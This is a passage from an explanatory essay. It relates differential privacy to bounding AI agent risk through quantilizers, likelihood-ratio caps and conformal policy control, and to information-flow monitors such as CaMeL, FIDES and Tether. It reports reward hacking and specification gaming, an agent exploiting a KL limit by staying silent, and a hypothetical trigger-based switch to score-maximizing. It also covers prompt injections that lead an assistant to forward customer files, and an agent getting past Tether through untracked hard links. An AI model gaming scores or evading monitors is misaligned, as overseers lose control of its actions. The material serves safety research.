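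Accounts differ on how much officials conceded in August. Hart understood officials to say that the Bureau would discontinue no products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports, based on attendees' notes, that officials confirmed they would pull entire data sets. These accounts could both be true if "product" means a whole survey and "data set" means some of its tables. Hawes told the audience, "There will be consequences," and officials agreed that small populations are the hardest to protect.

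Senator Elizabeth Warren has written to federal agencies to question the evidence for the order and the lack of consultation, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* In 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, sued over the Bureau's use of differential privacy in the 2020 census. The court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group refiled its case, which still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques. The administration has also proposed removing race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census, and CTData (2026) urged people to comment before the November 2 deadline.

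### Tables without a running total

With differential privacy, the Bureau could add up the privacy loss, ε, from everything it published. Exact counts have no finite ε, so the Bureau can't total their privacy loss. It can still set rules for each table, such as never publishing a count below 5, but tables that each follow such a rule can together reveal what it was meant to hide.

For example, a table on retirement shows that a small town has 12 residents aged 65 or over, 6 of them below the poverty line. A table on health shows that it has 11 residents aged 70 or over, 5 of them below the poverty line. Every count is at least 5, and so is the number of people above the poverty line in each table. But subtracting the second table from the first shows that the town has exactly one resident aged 65 to 69, whom the neighbours will be able to identify, and that this person is below the poverty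 line.

Both tables in this example comply with the rule, yet together they reveal the secret, so no theorem could turn the rule into a guarantee for several tables. Noise would have limited what they revealed. If each table had an ε of 0.25 for changing one person's answers, the pair would have an ε of at most 0.5. An attacker who started with even odds that the resident was poor could then become at most 62% confident, even if they knew everyone else's answers.

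Rounding has a similar weakness, because Dinur and Nissim's attack also works when the errors come from rounding. To prevent the attack, an office that answered millions of varied counts about a million people would have to round them to the nearest few thousand.

The Bureau could look for these problems by checking all its tables together before publishing a new one. It did much the same in its experiment on the 2010 census, so it has the tools. But such a check covers only the tables and outside data that the Bureau knows about, and the Bureau would have to repeat it whenever someone publishes more. A composition theorem requires only the ε of each release, and it also covers releases that nobody has thought of yet. Hart lists what will replace formal privacy accounting among the questions that the Bureau has not yet answered.

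### Could the permitted methods be safe enough?

A defender of the order could reply that statistics offices protected people for decades without such a theorem. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression. Nobody has documented an outsider using census tables to expose an identified person's answers. The acting director, George Cook, says the Bureau still interprets Title 13 as forbidding any publication that would allow re-identification, including by reconstruction.

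This reply is probably right for some products. The one-year ACS covers a sample of households in large areas, so an attacker usually doesn't know whether a given person is in the data, and few of the tables need to describe very small groups. But October's release is weak evidence, because CTData checked whether tables had gone missing, and we can infer little from that about how well the remaining tables protect people.

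The reply is much less convincing for the census, which includes everyone and reports on single blocks. A typical block has so few people, and the redistricting file so many categories, that a minimum count of 5 would probably remove most of the non-zero entries. The Bureau could make block data safe by publishing something closer to the 1980 file, but users would lose the detail they have relied on since. If it tries to keep most of that detail, it will have to assume that attackers are less capable than its own staff were when they rebuilt the 2010 records, even though computers and commercial data have improved since then.

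### Who could withdraw the guarantee

Differential privacy was in a weak political position for reasons largely unrelated to whether it worked. Its errors were public, unlike those from swapping, while its benefit was hard to show. It kept some people's answers secret, but no one can point to a particular person it protected from exposure.

The law did not do much to protect differential privacy either. Title 13 requires confidentiality but does not name a method or set a maximum ε. The Bureau adopted differential privacy by an internal decision, and the Department could end it with an order of about two pages. A later Secretary could revoke that order just as easily, perhaps before 2030, but by then the Bureau would have lost years of preparation.

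The employment data kept its noise because the states had written it into their agreements, and the Department's order does not override other legal obligations. Legal obligations could also protect the office assistant's guarantee. If the guarantee works by blocking some emails, staff will notice every blocked email but not the leaks it prevents, and a company that adopted it voluntarily can switch it off after a bad week. That would be harder if its customers' contracts or its insurance policy required the guarantee and stated the risk budget.

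## Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy

Differential privacy compares the output with Alice's data to the output without it, and we can compare two versions of an agent in the same way. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action after a given history. Suppose the company with the office assistant trusts an older version to cause little harm and wants to deploy a more capable one. The older version's policy is the reference policy. An action's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If this ratio never exceeds 10, the new version is at most 10 times as likely as the old one to choose a harmful action, and nobody has to list the harmful actions in advance.

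### Choosing from the best tenth

An agent that maximizes a score will sometimes find a way to get a high score that its designers would hate. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled one spot to collect the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing a score. It works as follows:

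1. Rank the reference policy's possible actions by their expected score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under the reference policy.

At q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the best tenth of what the reference policy would do. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

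The proof of its guarantee is short. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q under the reference policy, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does. If no harm is negative, each term grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the sum.

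For example, if the old assistant sends a customer's record to the wrong person in 1 of every 10,000 replies, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most 1 of every 1,000, however badly the company designed the score.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on the ratio can guarantee less harm. If all the harm comes from the action whose probability has risen the most, the expected harm is multiplied by exactly that action's ratio. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, and the reference policy takes that action one time in a million, the ratio is a million. Carey points out that adding a bonus for resembling the reference policy doesn't solve this, because the agent can still settle on a single action.

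The requirement that harm is never negative matters when the company counts net effects. Suppose the old assistant often causes small problems but occasionally uncovers a fraud, so its unscored effects balance out. A quantilizer might keep the problems and drop the discoveries. Carey shows that if unscored benefits and unscored harms can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee. A company that counts leaked records avoids this problem because the count can't go below zero.

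Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the reference. The quantilizers did better than score-maximizing agents on all three tasks. Only one, with q = 0.01 on a hopping-robot task, did much better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Best-of-N sampling, a method common in practice, is closely related to the quantilizer. A language model writes N responses, and a second model picks the one with the highest predicted score. The system can give a particular response only if it is among the N samples, so it is at most N times as likely to give that response as the language model is in a single sample. This limit on the likelihood ratio is loose when N is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and Block, 2025) proves that best-of-N then suffers from reward hacking, picking responses that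 exploit errors in the predicted score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant that provably eliminates reward hacking when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

### From one action to an episode

The office assistant takes 100 actions in an episode, and each one affects what it sees next. Write h for the history before a step, a for the action and o for the result. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the reference policy and E for the environment, which includes the customers, the mail server and anyone who attacks the system. Under the new policy, the probability of a whole run of T steps is

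P(run) = π(a₁|h₁) · E(o₁|h₁, a₁) × … × π(a_T|h_T) · E(o_T|h_T, a_T)

The probability under the reference policy, P₀, has π₀ in place of π but the same E terms. When we divide one by the other, the E terms cancel:

P(run) / P₀(run) = π(a₁|h₁)/π₀(a₁|h₁) × … × π(a_T|h_T)/π₀(a_T|h_T)

If the ratio at each step is at most r, the ratio for a run of T steps is at most rᵀ. The same bound holds when we add up all the runs that contain a given harm, so the new policy is at most rᵀ times as likely as the reference policy to cause that harm. The company can calculate both policies' probabilities, so it can enforce this bound without knowing anything about the environment. The proof requires only that the environment responds to what the agent does, not to which policy it follows. Differential privacy is similar in that it holds whatever the attacker knows.

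The problem is the size of rᵀ. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each of 10 steps can make a bad outcome up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. Some cases reach this bound. Suppose the assistant goes through ten checks before sending a file, and the file leaks only if it skips all ten. The old version skips each check 10% of the time, so it leaks the file once in 10 billion episodes on average. If the score rewards speed, skipping makes up the top-scoring tenth of actions at every check, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always skips and leaks the file every time. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

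To keep the factor at 10 over 100 steps, each step's ratio could be at most 1.023. The assistant could then rule out only the worst 2.3% of its actions at each step, which would hardly improve it.

The company could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead. The old version would write 100 plans for the week's complaints, and the assistant would carry out one of the ten best, chosen at random. The factor would then be 10 for the whole episode. But each plan would have to cover how to respond to emails that haven't arrived yet, and the company would have to score the plans by their predicted outcomes.

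Another way to avoid the exponential factor is to assume more about the reference policy. Suppose that after every possible history, its chance of causing harm at the next step is at most one in a million. With q = 0.1, the new policy's chance at each step is at most one in 100,000, so its total chance over 10 steps is at most one in 10,000. The example with ten checks violates this assumption, because once the assistant has skipped nine of them, the old version has a 10% chance of leaking the file at the next step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to many-step problems under the assumption that costs are independent across steps, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy.

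*RECREG* (2026) also adds up risks instead of multiplying ratios. It gives each step a risk allowance and switches to a fallback policy when the new policy's action would exceed that allowance. If the allowances total 1 in 1,000, the probability of harm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the episode. The theorem assumes that the fallback policy is safe enough from every starting point.

### When the square-root saving carries over

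The logarithm of the likelihood ratio behaves like the privacy loss and adds up over the steps of an episode. If each step's ratio is always between e^(−0.1) and e^0.1, the composition theorems apply unchanged, even though each action depends on earlier results. Suppose the reference policy's risk is 1 in 100,000 per episode. Over 100 steps, basic composition bounds the new policy's risk at 22,000 times that, or 0.22. Advanced composition lowers the bound to 550 times the reference risk plus a δ of one in a million, or about 0.0055.

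The true worst case is lower still and, as in differential privacy, is equivalent to randomized response. At each step, the reference policy makes the riskier of two choices 47.5% of the time, and the new policy makes it 52.5% of the time. If the harm happens when at least 69 of the 100 choices are the riskier one, the reference policy causes it in about 1 of every 90,000 episodes and the new policy in about 1 of every 1,700. With a reference risk of exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst case is about 1 in 2,000, which is within the company's risk budget of 1 in 1,000.

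However, a policy this close to the old one is only slightly better. If the score favours one of two choices at every step, the new policy makes that choice about five more times per 100 steps than the old one does.

The lower limit on the ratio is also a strange requirement for an agent, because it forces the new policy to keep taking every action the old one took, including the bad ones, at least 90% as often. Privacy needs both limits because an attacker can learn from an output becoming either more or less likely. A company that wants to prevent harm needs only the upper limit, since it would want the agent to stop taking bad actions completely.

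But without the lower limit, the square-root saving disappears. Let r be the cap on each step's ratio, and suppose that at every step the reference policy takes the highest-scoring action with probability 1/r. A new policy that always takes this action respects the cap, but its ratio is r at every step, so no steps with a ratio below 1 offset the others. The reference policy takes the highest-scoring action at all T steps with probability 1/rᵀ, while the new policy does so with certainty. A bound of the form "a factor times the reference risk, plus δ" therefore needs a factor of at least (1 − δ)rᵀ. For r = e^0.1, T = 100 and δ = one in a million, this is about 22,000.

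We should expect this from optimization, since Taylor proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method with a given cap. Every action it takes, except one that straddles the cut-off, has a ratio of exactly 1/q, so the harder a company trains a policy under the cap, the closer the policy gets to the worst case.

### Setting the cap from recorded data

Even for a single action, the company has to decide how large a ratio to allow. Developers usually tune such limits by trial and error. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the limit from the reference policy's records and a risk budget, α, that the company declares. The method builds on conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a setting from past data.

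The constrained policy gives each action either its probability under the new policy or β times its probability under the reference policy, whichever is smaller. It then rescales these values so that they add up to 1. Suppose the office assistant can answer a customer in three ways, and β = 2.

| Reply | Reference policy | New policy | After the cap | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
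| Detailed | 9% | 50% | 18% | 36% |
| With a record attached | 1% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The rescaling doubles every figure here, so the final ratio can reach 4, twice the value of β.

A language model can write too many different replies to list in a table, so the method uses rejection sampling. The new policy proposes a reply, and the system accepts it with probability β·π₀/π, or always if that is more than 1. If the system rejects the reply, the new policy proposes another. In this example, the system accepts a standard reply every time, a detailed one 36% of the time and an attachment 10% of the time. It rejects about half of all proposals, so the assistant does about twice as much computing.

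To choose β, the company looks at 10,000 replies from the old version. Suppose 100 of them had attachments, five of those went to the wrong person, and nothing else went wrong. At β = 2, attachments are four times as common under the constrained policy, so each of the five errors counts four times, for 20 in total. The company then adds an imaginary harmful reply with the largest possible weight, 4. This gives 24 harms in 10,004 replies, or 0.24%. At β = 3, the same calculation gives 0.30%. If the risk budget is 0.25%, the company can use β = 2 but not β = 3.

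The search has to start at the most cautious value and stop before the first one that fails. If a company instead estimated the risk of every value and picked the least cautious one that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated by chance.

Prinster and colleagues prove that for a harm that either happens or doesn't, and an α below one half, the constrained policy's risk is at most

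α + (1 − α)s

where s is the average relative change in β when one record in the data replaces another. This extra term can matter a lot when α is small. If α is 1 in 1,000 and swapping a record typically changes β by 1%, the bound is about 1.1%, or 11 times the risk budget.

The theorem has several other conditions:

- The reference policy's true risk must be at most α.
- The mix of situations that the agent faces must stay the same.
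- The company must be able to calculate the probability of each action under both policies, and neither policy may rule out an action that the other allows.
- The theorem assumes exact weights for the records, which would take far too long to compute, so the software approximates them.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it could hold overall while one kind of customer faces a much higher risk.

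The paper reports three experiments:

- *Medical questions.* The method filtered claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers so that no more than a chosen share of the remaining claims were false. It met the target at every level tested, and kept at least as many true claims as the methods it was compared with. This experiment tested the underlying statistics but did not constrain a policy.
- *Choosing training data.* A program picked examples from three datasets to learn from, while trying to avoid ones marked as infeasible. The method kept violations to the target of 20% while the program's predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than those of a program without the constraint.
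- *Designing sequences.* A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simulation of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These results show that the calibration works and that some caution can improve performance. But the risk budgets were hundreds of times larger than the office assistant's, and the harms were false claims and wasted attempts. The method would also be hard to apply to a 100-step episode. If the company treats the whole episode as one action, each record's weight becomes a product of 100 ratios, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

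### The same idea for copyright

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a one-sided ratio to limit copying. A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, any output is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from a "safe" model trained without that work. A model trained without a novel is extremely unlikely to write a page of it, and multiplying that probability by a modest factor still leaves it tiny.

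To build such a model, the developer splits the training data in two so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The final model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If each model reproduces a different memorized text half the time but they otherwise agree, the final model never reproduces either text. Unlike differential privacy, this method requires no added noise. A more practical version uses rejection sampling, much like conformal policy control.

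The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that even when k is tiny, each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. Over n prompts, the factor of 2ᵏ becomes 2ⁿᵏ, the same exponential growth that an agent faces over an episode. Cohen also constructs a model in which k depends on the prompt, and describing a book's ideas is enough to get its full text.

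Other critics, whom Cohen summarizes, object that copying a text from one source is still infringement even if the copier could have found it elsewhere, and that developers can't realistically remove every duplicate of a work from the data. Cohen proposes a stronger definition, which covers everything a user does with the model. He proves that differentially private training satisfies this definition, but only if the developer has solved the problem of duplicates.

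### Who says the reference policy is safe?

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to show that its baseline is harmless, but a company that wants to know how likely its AI agent is to do harm needs a figure for the reference policy's own risk of harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that loosening a quantilizer's limit increases risk while seeming to improve performance, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

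Testing can estimate the old version's risk, but only slowly. With a factor of 10 for the whole episode and a risk budget of 1 in 1,000, the old version's risk must be at most 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 30,000 episodes without any harm, which a busy company might have.

The harder problem is that this figure applies only to the conditions in which the company measured it. The bound on the ratio holds in any environment, but the reference policy's risk varies between environments. Suppose an attacker emails the assistant hidden instructions to forward a customer's file, and the old version would obey 30% of the time. A factor of 10 then allows the new version to obey every time. The theorem still holds but gives no protection, and years of ordinary mail would not have revealed the problem.

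Updates cause a similar problem. If the company allows a factor of 10 at each replacement of the assistant and uses the latest version as the new reference, the third replacement could be 1,000 times as risky as the original. To avoid this, the company has to compare each new version with the original, as Prinster and colleagues do, or measure the risk again each time.

### Imitating people

The trusted policy is often a person's. Nobody can write down the probability that a careful office worker would take each action, so developers train a model to imitate people and then limit how far a second model can differ from the imitator. Chatbot developers have commonly done this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy. Such a penalty is weaker than a cap on the ratio, because a low average can include a few very large values.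 If the KL divergence for a whole episode is only 0.1, a harm that has a 1 in 100,000 chance under the imitator can still reach a probability of about 1.6% under the new policy.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such limits are unreliable when the trusted policy is an imitator of people. Training teaches the imitator to give a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose no office worker would ever send the customer database to a stranger, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives it a probability of 1%. A new policy that sends the database 1% of the time would stay within the limit, because it matches the imitator exactly.

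They prove that this gets worse in new situations, at least for an ideal imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen, giving shorter ones more weight. One such program behaves like a careful worker until the first email in Icelandic arrives, then does whatever gets the highest score. Until then, it fits the data exactly as well as the program that is always careful. If its extra instructions take 1,000 bits, its weight is at least 2^(−1000) times that of the always-careful program, and more data from ordinary days won't reduce this ratio. So a policy that switches to maximizing its score after the Icelandic email has a likelihood ratio to the imitator of at most about 2^1000, however long it continues.

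That number is so large that a cap of 10 on the whole episode would still make the switch practically impossible, and a cap of e^0.1 on every step would rule out a sudden switch. A limit on the average KL divergence would not prevent one. If the average may be 0.1 per step, the total allowed over about 7,000 steps is enough for a ratio of 2^1000, and the agent can use it all on a single switch. More training data helps very little, because it only removes events that have already happened from the list of possible triggers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

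No real model is an ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Both parts used Mixtral, an open language model, and the agent had a limit on its total KL divergence from that model. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and this was less risky than a conversation. The agent used much of the permitted divergence in the first few replies, after which staying silent added almost none.

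With a limit of 10, the agent was silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons. It preferred the original to the agent with the higher limit in 89%. A ratio of e^10 is about 22,000, the same factor that 100 steps at e^0.1 each allow. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

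The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, for only a small penalty, push an imitator into a simple behaviour that people would not show, and then keep it up. But the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the behaviour it settled on, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing a score.

The proposed solution is a more cautious imitator, which uses several plausible accounts of how the person behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of these accounts is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The copyright method also takes the smaller of two models' probabilities,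 but it then rescales the result and so loses this property.

The imitator's requests for help become rare over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, though they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

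Conformal policy control avoids part of the objection by measuring how often the imitator itself causes harm, so the company doesn't need to assume that the imitator is as careful as the people it learned from. This measurement works well if next month's mail resembles last month's, but it doesn't help with an event that has never happened before, because the records contain no examples of how the imitator would respond.

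If the reference policy has zero probability of taking an action, no finite ratio can raise that probability for the new policy. Testing can't establish that a probability is exactly zero, but a mail program can make it zero by refusing to send customer records to unapproved addresses. The program would also stop the new version directly, so the company wouldn't need to compare the two policies.

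## Proving where an agent's data can go

A mail program that blocks emails containing customer records from going to unapproved addresses must identify which emails contain them. This is easy if an AI assistant attaches the file, but the assistant might instead copy two lines of a record into its notes and write an email from those notes forty steps later. Information-flow control, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s, handles such cases by labeling every piece of data. Anything made from the data inherits its label, and a rule outside the model checks the label before each email goes out, so the mail program never has to interpret the text.

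### Labels for the office assistant

A confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read something. When the assistant makes something new from several inputs, only people who can read all of the inputs can read the result. An email can be sent only if every recipient is in its label.

| What the assistant writes from | Who may read the result | Can it go to Alice? |
|---|---|---|
| The price list | Everyone | Yes |
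| Alice's record and the price list | Alice and staff | Yes |
| Alice's record and Bob's record | Staff | No |

Under this rule, a paraphrase of customer data still counts as customer data, because the label depends on the information the assistant had when it wrote the email, not on the email's wording. The drawback is that the rule also blocks an email to Alice that contains nothing about Bob if the assistant had Bob's record in its context.

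Since labels change as the agent works, the rule can allow an action and later refuse the same one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless status report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and runs the same upload command again. The rule allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report now has the inventory's label.

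A separate set of labels marks data as trusted or untrusted to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent obeys them. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that lets an agent take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if it chose that action based on trusted data. The confidentiality rule can't prevent an injection by itself, but it still stops an attacker who takes over the assistant from making it send Alice's record to a stranger.

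### Why nothing accumulates

The guarantee for a whole episode follows by induction. The claim is that before every step, each piece of data the assistant holds, including its own notes and conversation, has a label no wider than that of any record it was made from.

1. At the start, the only data are the original records and messages, which the company has labelled correctly.
2. If a step makes something new, its label includes only people who may read all of its inputs. So the new label is no wider than any input's label, and the claim still holds.
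3. If a step sends an email, the rule has checked that everyone it is addressed to is in the email's label. By the claim, they may all read every record that the email was made from.

The same argument applies at every step, so the probability of a forbidden email is zero at each one and zero for an episode of any length. By contrast, the bound from a cap on the likelihood ratio grew with every step.

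The proof also doesn't depend on how the model chooses its actions, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. And the company doesn't need a trusted older version of the assistant for comparison.

### CaMeL and FIDES

An agent that follows the rules strictly soon can't do much, because a language model reads its whole conversation before it writes each word. Once the assistant has read one email from outside, everything it does next depends on untrusted data. If it has read two customers' records, it can write only to staff.

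CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program to carry out the request.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program needs it to, for example to summarize an email. It cannot use any tools.
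3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security rules before each tool call.

The planning model finishes writing the program before any untrusted text arrives. An instruction hidden in that text can affect which planned branch the program takes and what the summary says, but it can't add a new action.

Microsoft's system, FIDES, lets the planning model keep making decisions as results come in. If a result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. To send a colleague a summary of the latest three emails, the planning model has a quarantined model summarize the stored emails, then sends the summary without reading it. An attacker could still make the summary wrong but could not choose who receives it.

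Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through prompt injection. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
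| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either agent with checks, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues rejected after reading them. But averaged over the four settings, task success fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. The drop is smaller with better models. FIDES outperformed the ordinary agent with checks by 8 percentage points using GPT-4o and by 16 using OpenAI's o1.

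The security result depends on knowing which fields attackers will use, and a company can't know that in advance. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so their labels covered every attack in the test.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task success. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of the tasks with its security rules off, and 37.5% with them on. The uncertainty is large because there were only 16 tasks, each tried three times. Banking is also a hard case, because many of its tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant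 to prevent.

Garby and colleagues also found that in about two-thirds of task-attack pairs, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. Writing the plan first usually stops these attacks without any labels.

Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if CaMeL protects each one. If one agent includes untrusted text in its instructions to another, the second agent treats the text as trusted. Differential privacy guarantees add up without coordination, but agents have to send each other untrusted data separately from their instructions, with its labels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% when the agents also sent untrusted data this way.

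### What the theorems say

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy: any sequence of actions that the agent might carry out has the same effect on everything public when run on two databases that differ only in their confidential data. The theorem treats the model as deterministic, and it doesn't cover what someone could learn from the agent's choice of actions. For example, the assistant might send a supplier the public price list only when Alice's account is overdrawn. The price list contains nothing from her record, but a supplier who knows about this pattern learns something about her account. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger property because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read confidential data.

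CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only if the program changes the variable. For example, a program might set a public flag to "yes", then change it to "no" if Alice's balance is low. If her balance is high, the program doesn't change the flag, so the flag keeps its public label even though it reveals that her balance is high.

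To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a stronger property, noninterference, for every program in it. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The interpreter they verified is the same one that runs the agent and calls the model.

Their theorem is close to a differential privacy guarantee. For programs that always finish, every public output has exactly the same probability whatever the secrets are, which is differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0. If a program sometimes stops early, for example because a rule blocks it, the probabilities can differ by at most the chance of not finishing, which acts as a δ. An agent they built in this language completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

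### Checking the rules as well as the code

Even a perfect interpreter can't make up for a gap in the rules. The policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for Tether, Google DeepMind's monitor for coding agents, has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, which is too much for anyone to check reliably by reading.

Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records what the command does. It translates the record into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", updates the labels, and applies the rules. Tether keeps the changes if the rules allow every action and discards them otherwise.

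Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of these rules that hold for any number of actions. For example, secret data never enters the agent's conversation, and the agent can never send anything to a blocked website. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checked them, so nobody has to trust the model.

They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command.

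| Monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% covers 344 attacks that Tether can model. It excludes attacks that used databases or background programs, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data, such as putting harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by understanding the content. They also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether might stop more harmless work on new tasks.

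The proofs cover the simple actions, but no theorem shows that Tether translates commands into them correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating many ways to move the same data and by having another AI agent try to get past the monitor. At first the agent succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of fixes the agent no longer succeeded, though the researchers tried only ten tasks.

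Other systems differ in what they prove and what they leave unproven. *FAVA* (2026) uses a logic solver to check that data with a forbidden label can't reach an output, but the check covers only the map of permissions it has built. Some of the Lean proofs in *Agenra* (2026) are about functions it actually runs and others are about simplified models of them, but none cover the hidden effects of tools. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's long-term memory, has a machine-checked theorem about integrity, but its probability bounds are worked out only on paper. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires each tool call to come with a proof that it keeps the contract, so nobody has to write separate permission rules. Companies can already get simpler tools of this kind, such as one in NVIDIA's OpenShell software that uses formal logic to verify what a policy permits.

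### Exceptions, counted in bits

With ε = 0, we could learn nothing about the data from a published statistic. Strict noninterference limits an agent in much the same way, because many useful tasks require it to act on protected or untrusted data.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to check new emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. Whether to add one depends on untrusted text. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and the rules can make an exception for yes-or-no answers. A single yes or no can't carry a hidden instruction, but an attacker can still decide which answer the agent gets.

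Exceptions for confidential data work the same way, and their effects add up. Suppose Alice's record contains a random six-digit security code, and the company lets its assistant answer outsiders' yes-or-no questions about records. Someone asks whether the code is 500,000 or higher, then whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range, and so on. Each answer releases one bit, so twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities, enough to identify any six-digit code. The rules allow each of these answers, so the company still needs a budget that limits the total information released.

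Quantitative information flow is the branch of security research that measures such leaks. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, and the bits from separate answers add. Suppose an attacker's best single guess at the secret is right with probability p, and the attacker then sees answers carrying at most b bits in total. There are at most 2^b different sets of answers, and for each set, the probability that it occurs and the attacker then guesses correctly is at most p. The attacker's overall chance is therefore at most 2^b · p. After 10 bits, the chance of guessing the security code rises from one in a million to at most about 1 in 1,000.

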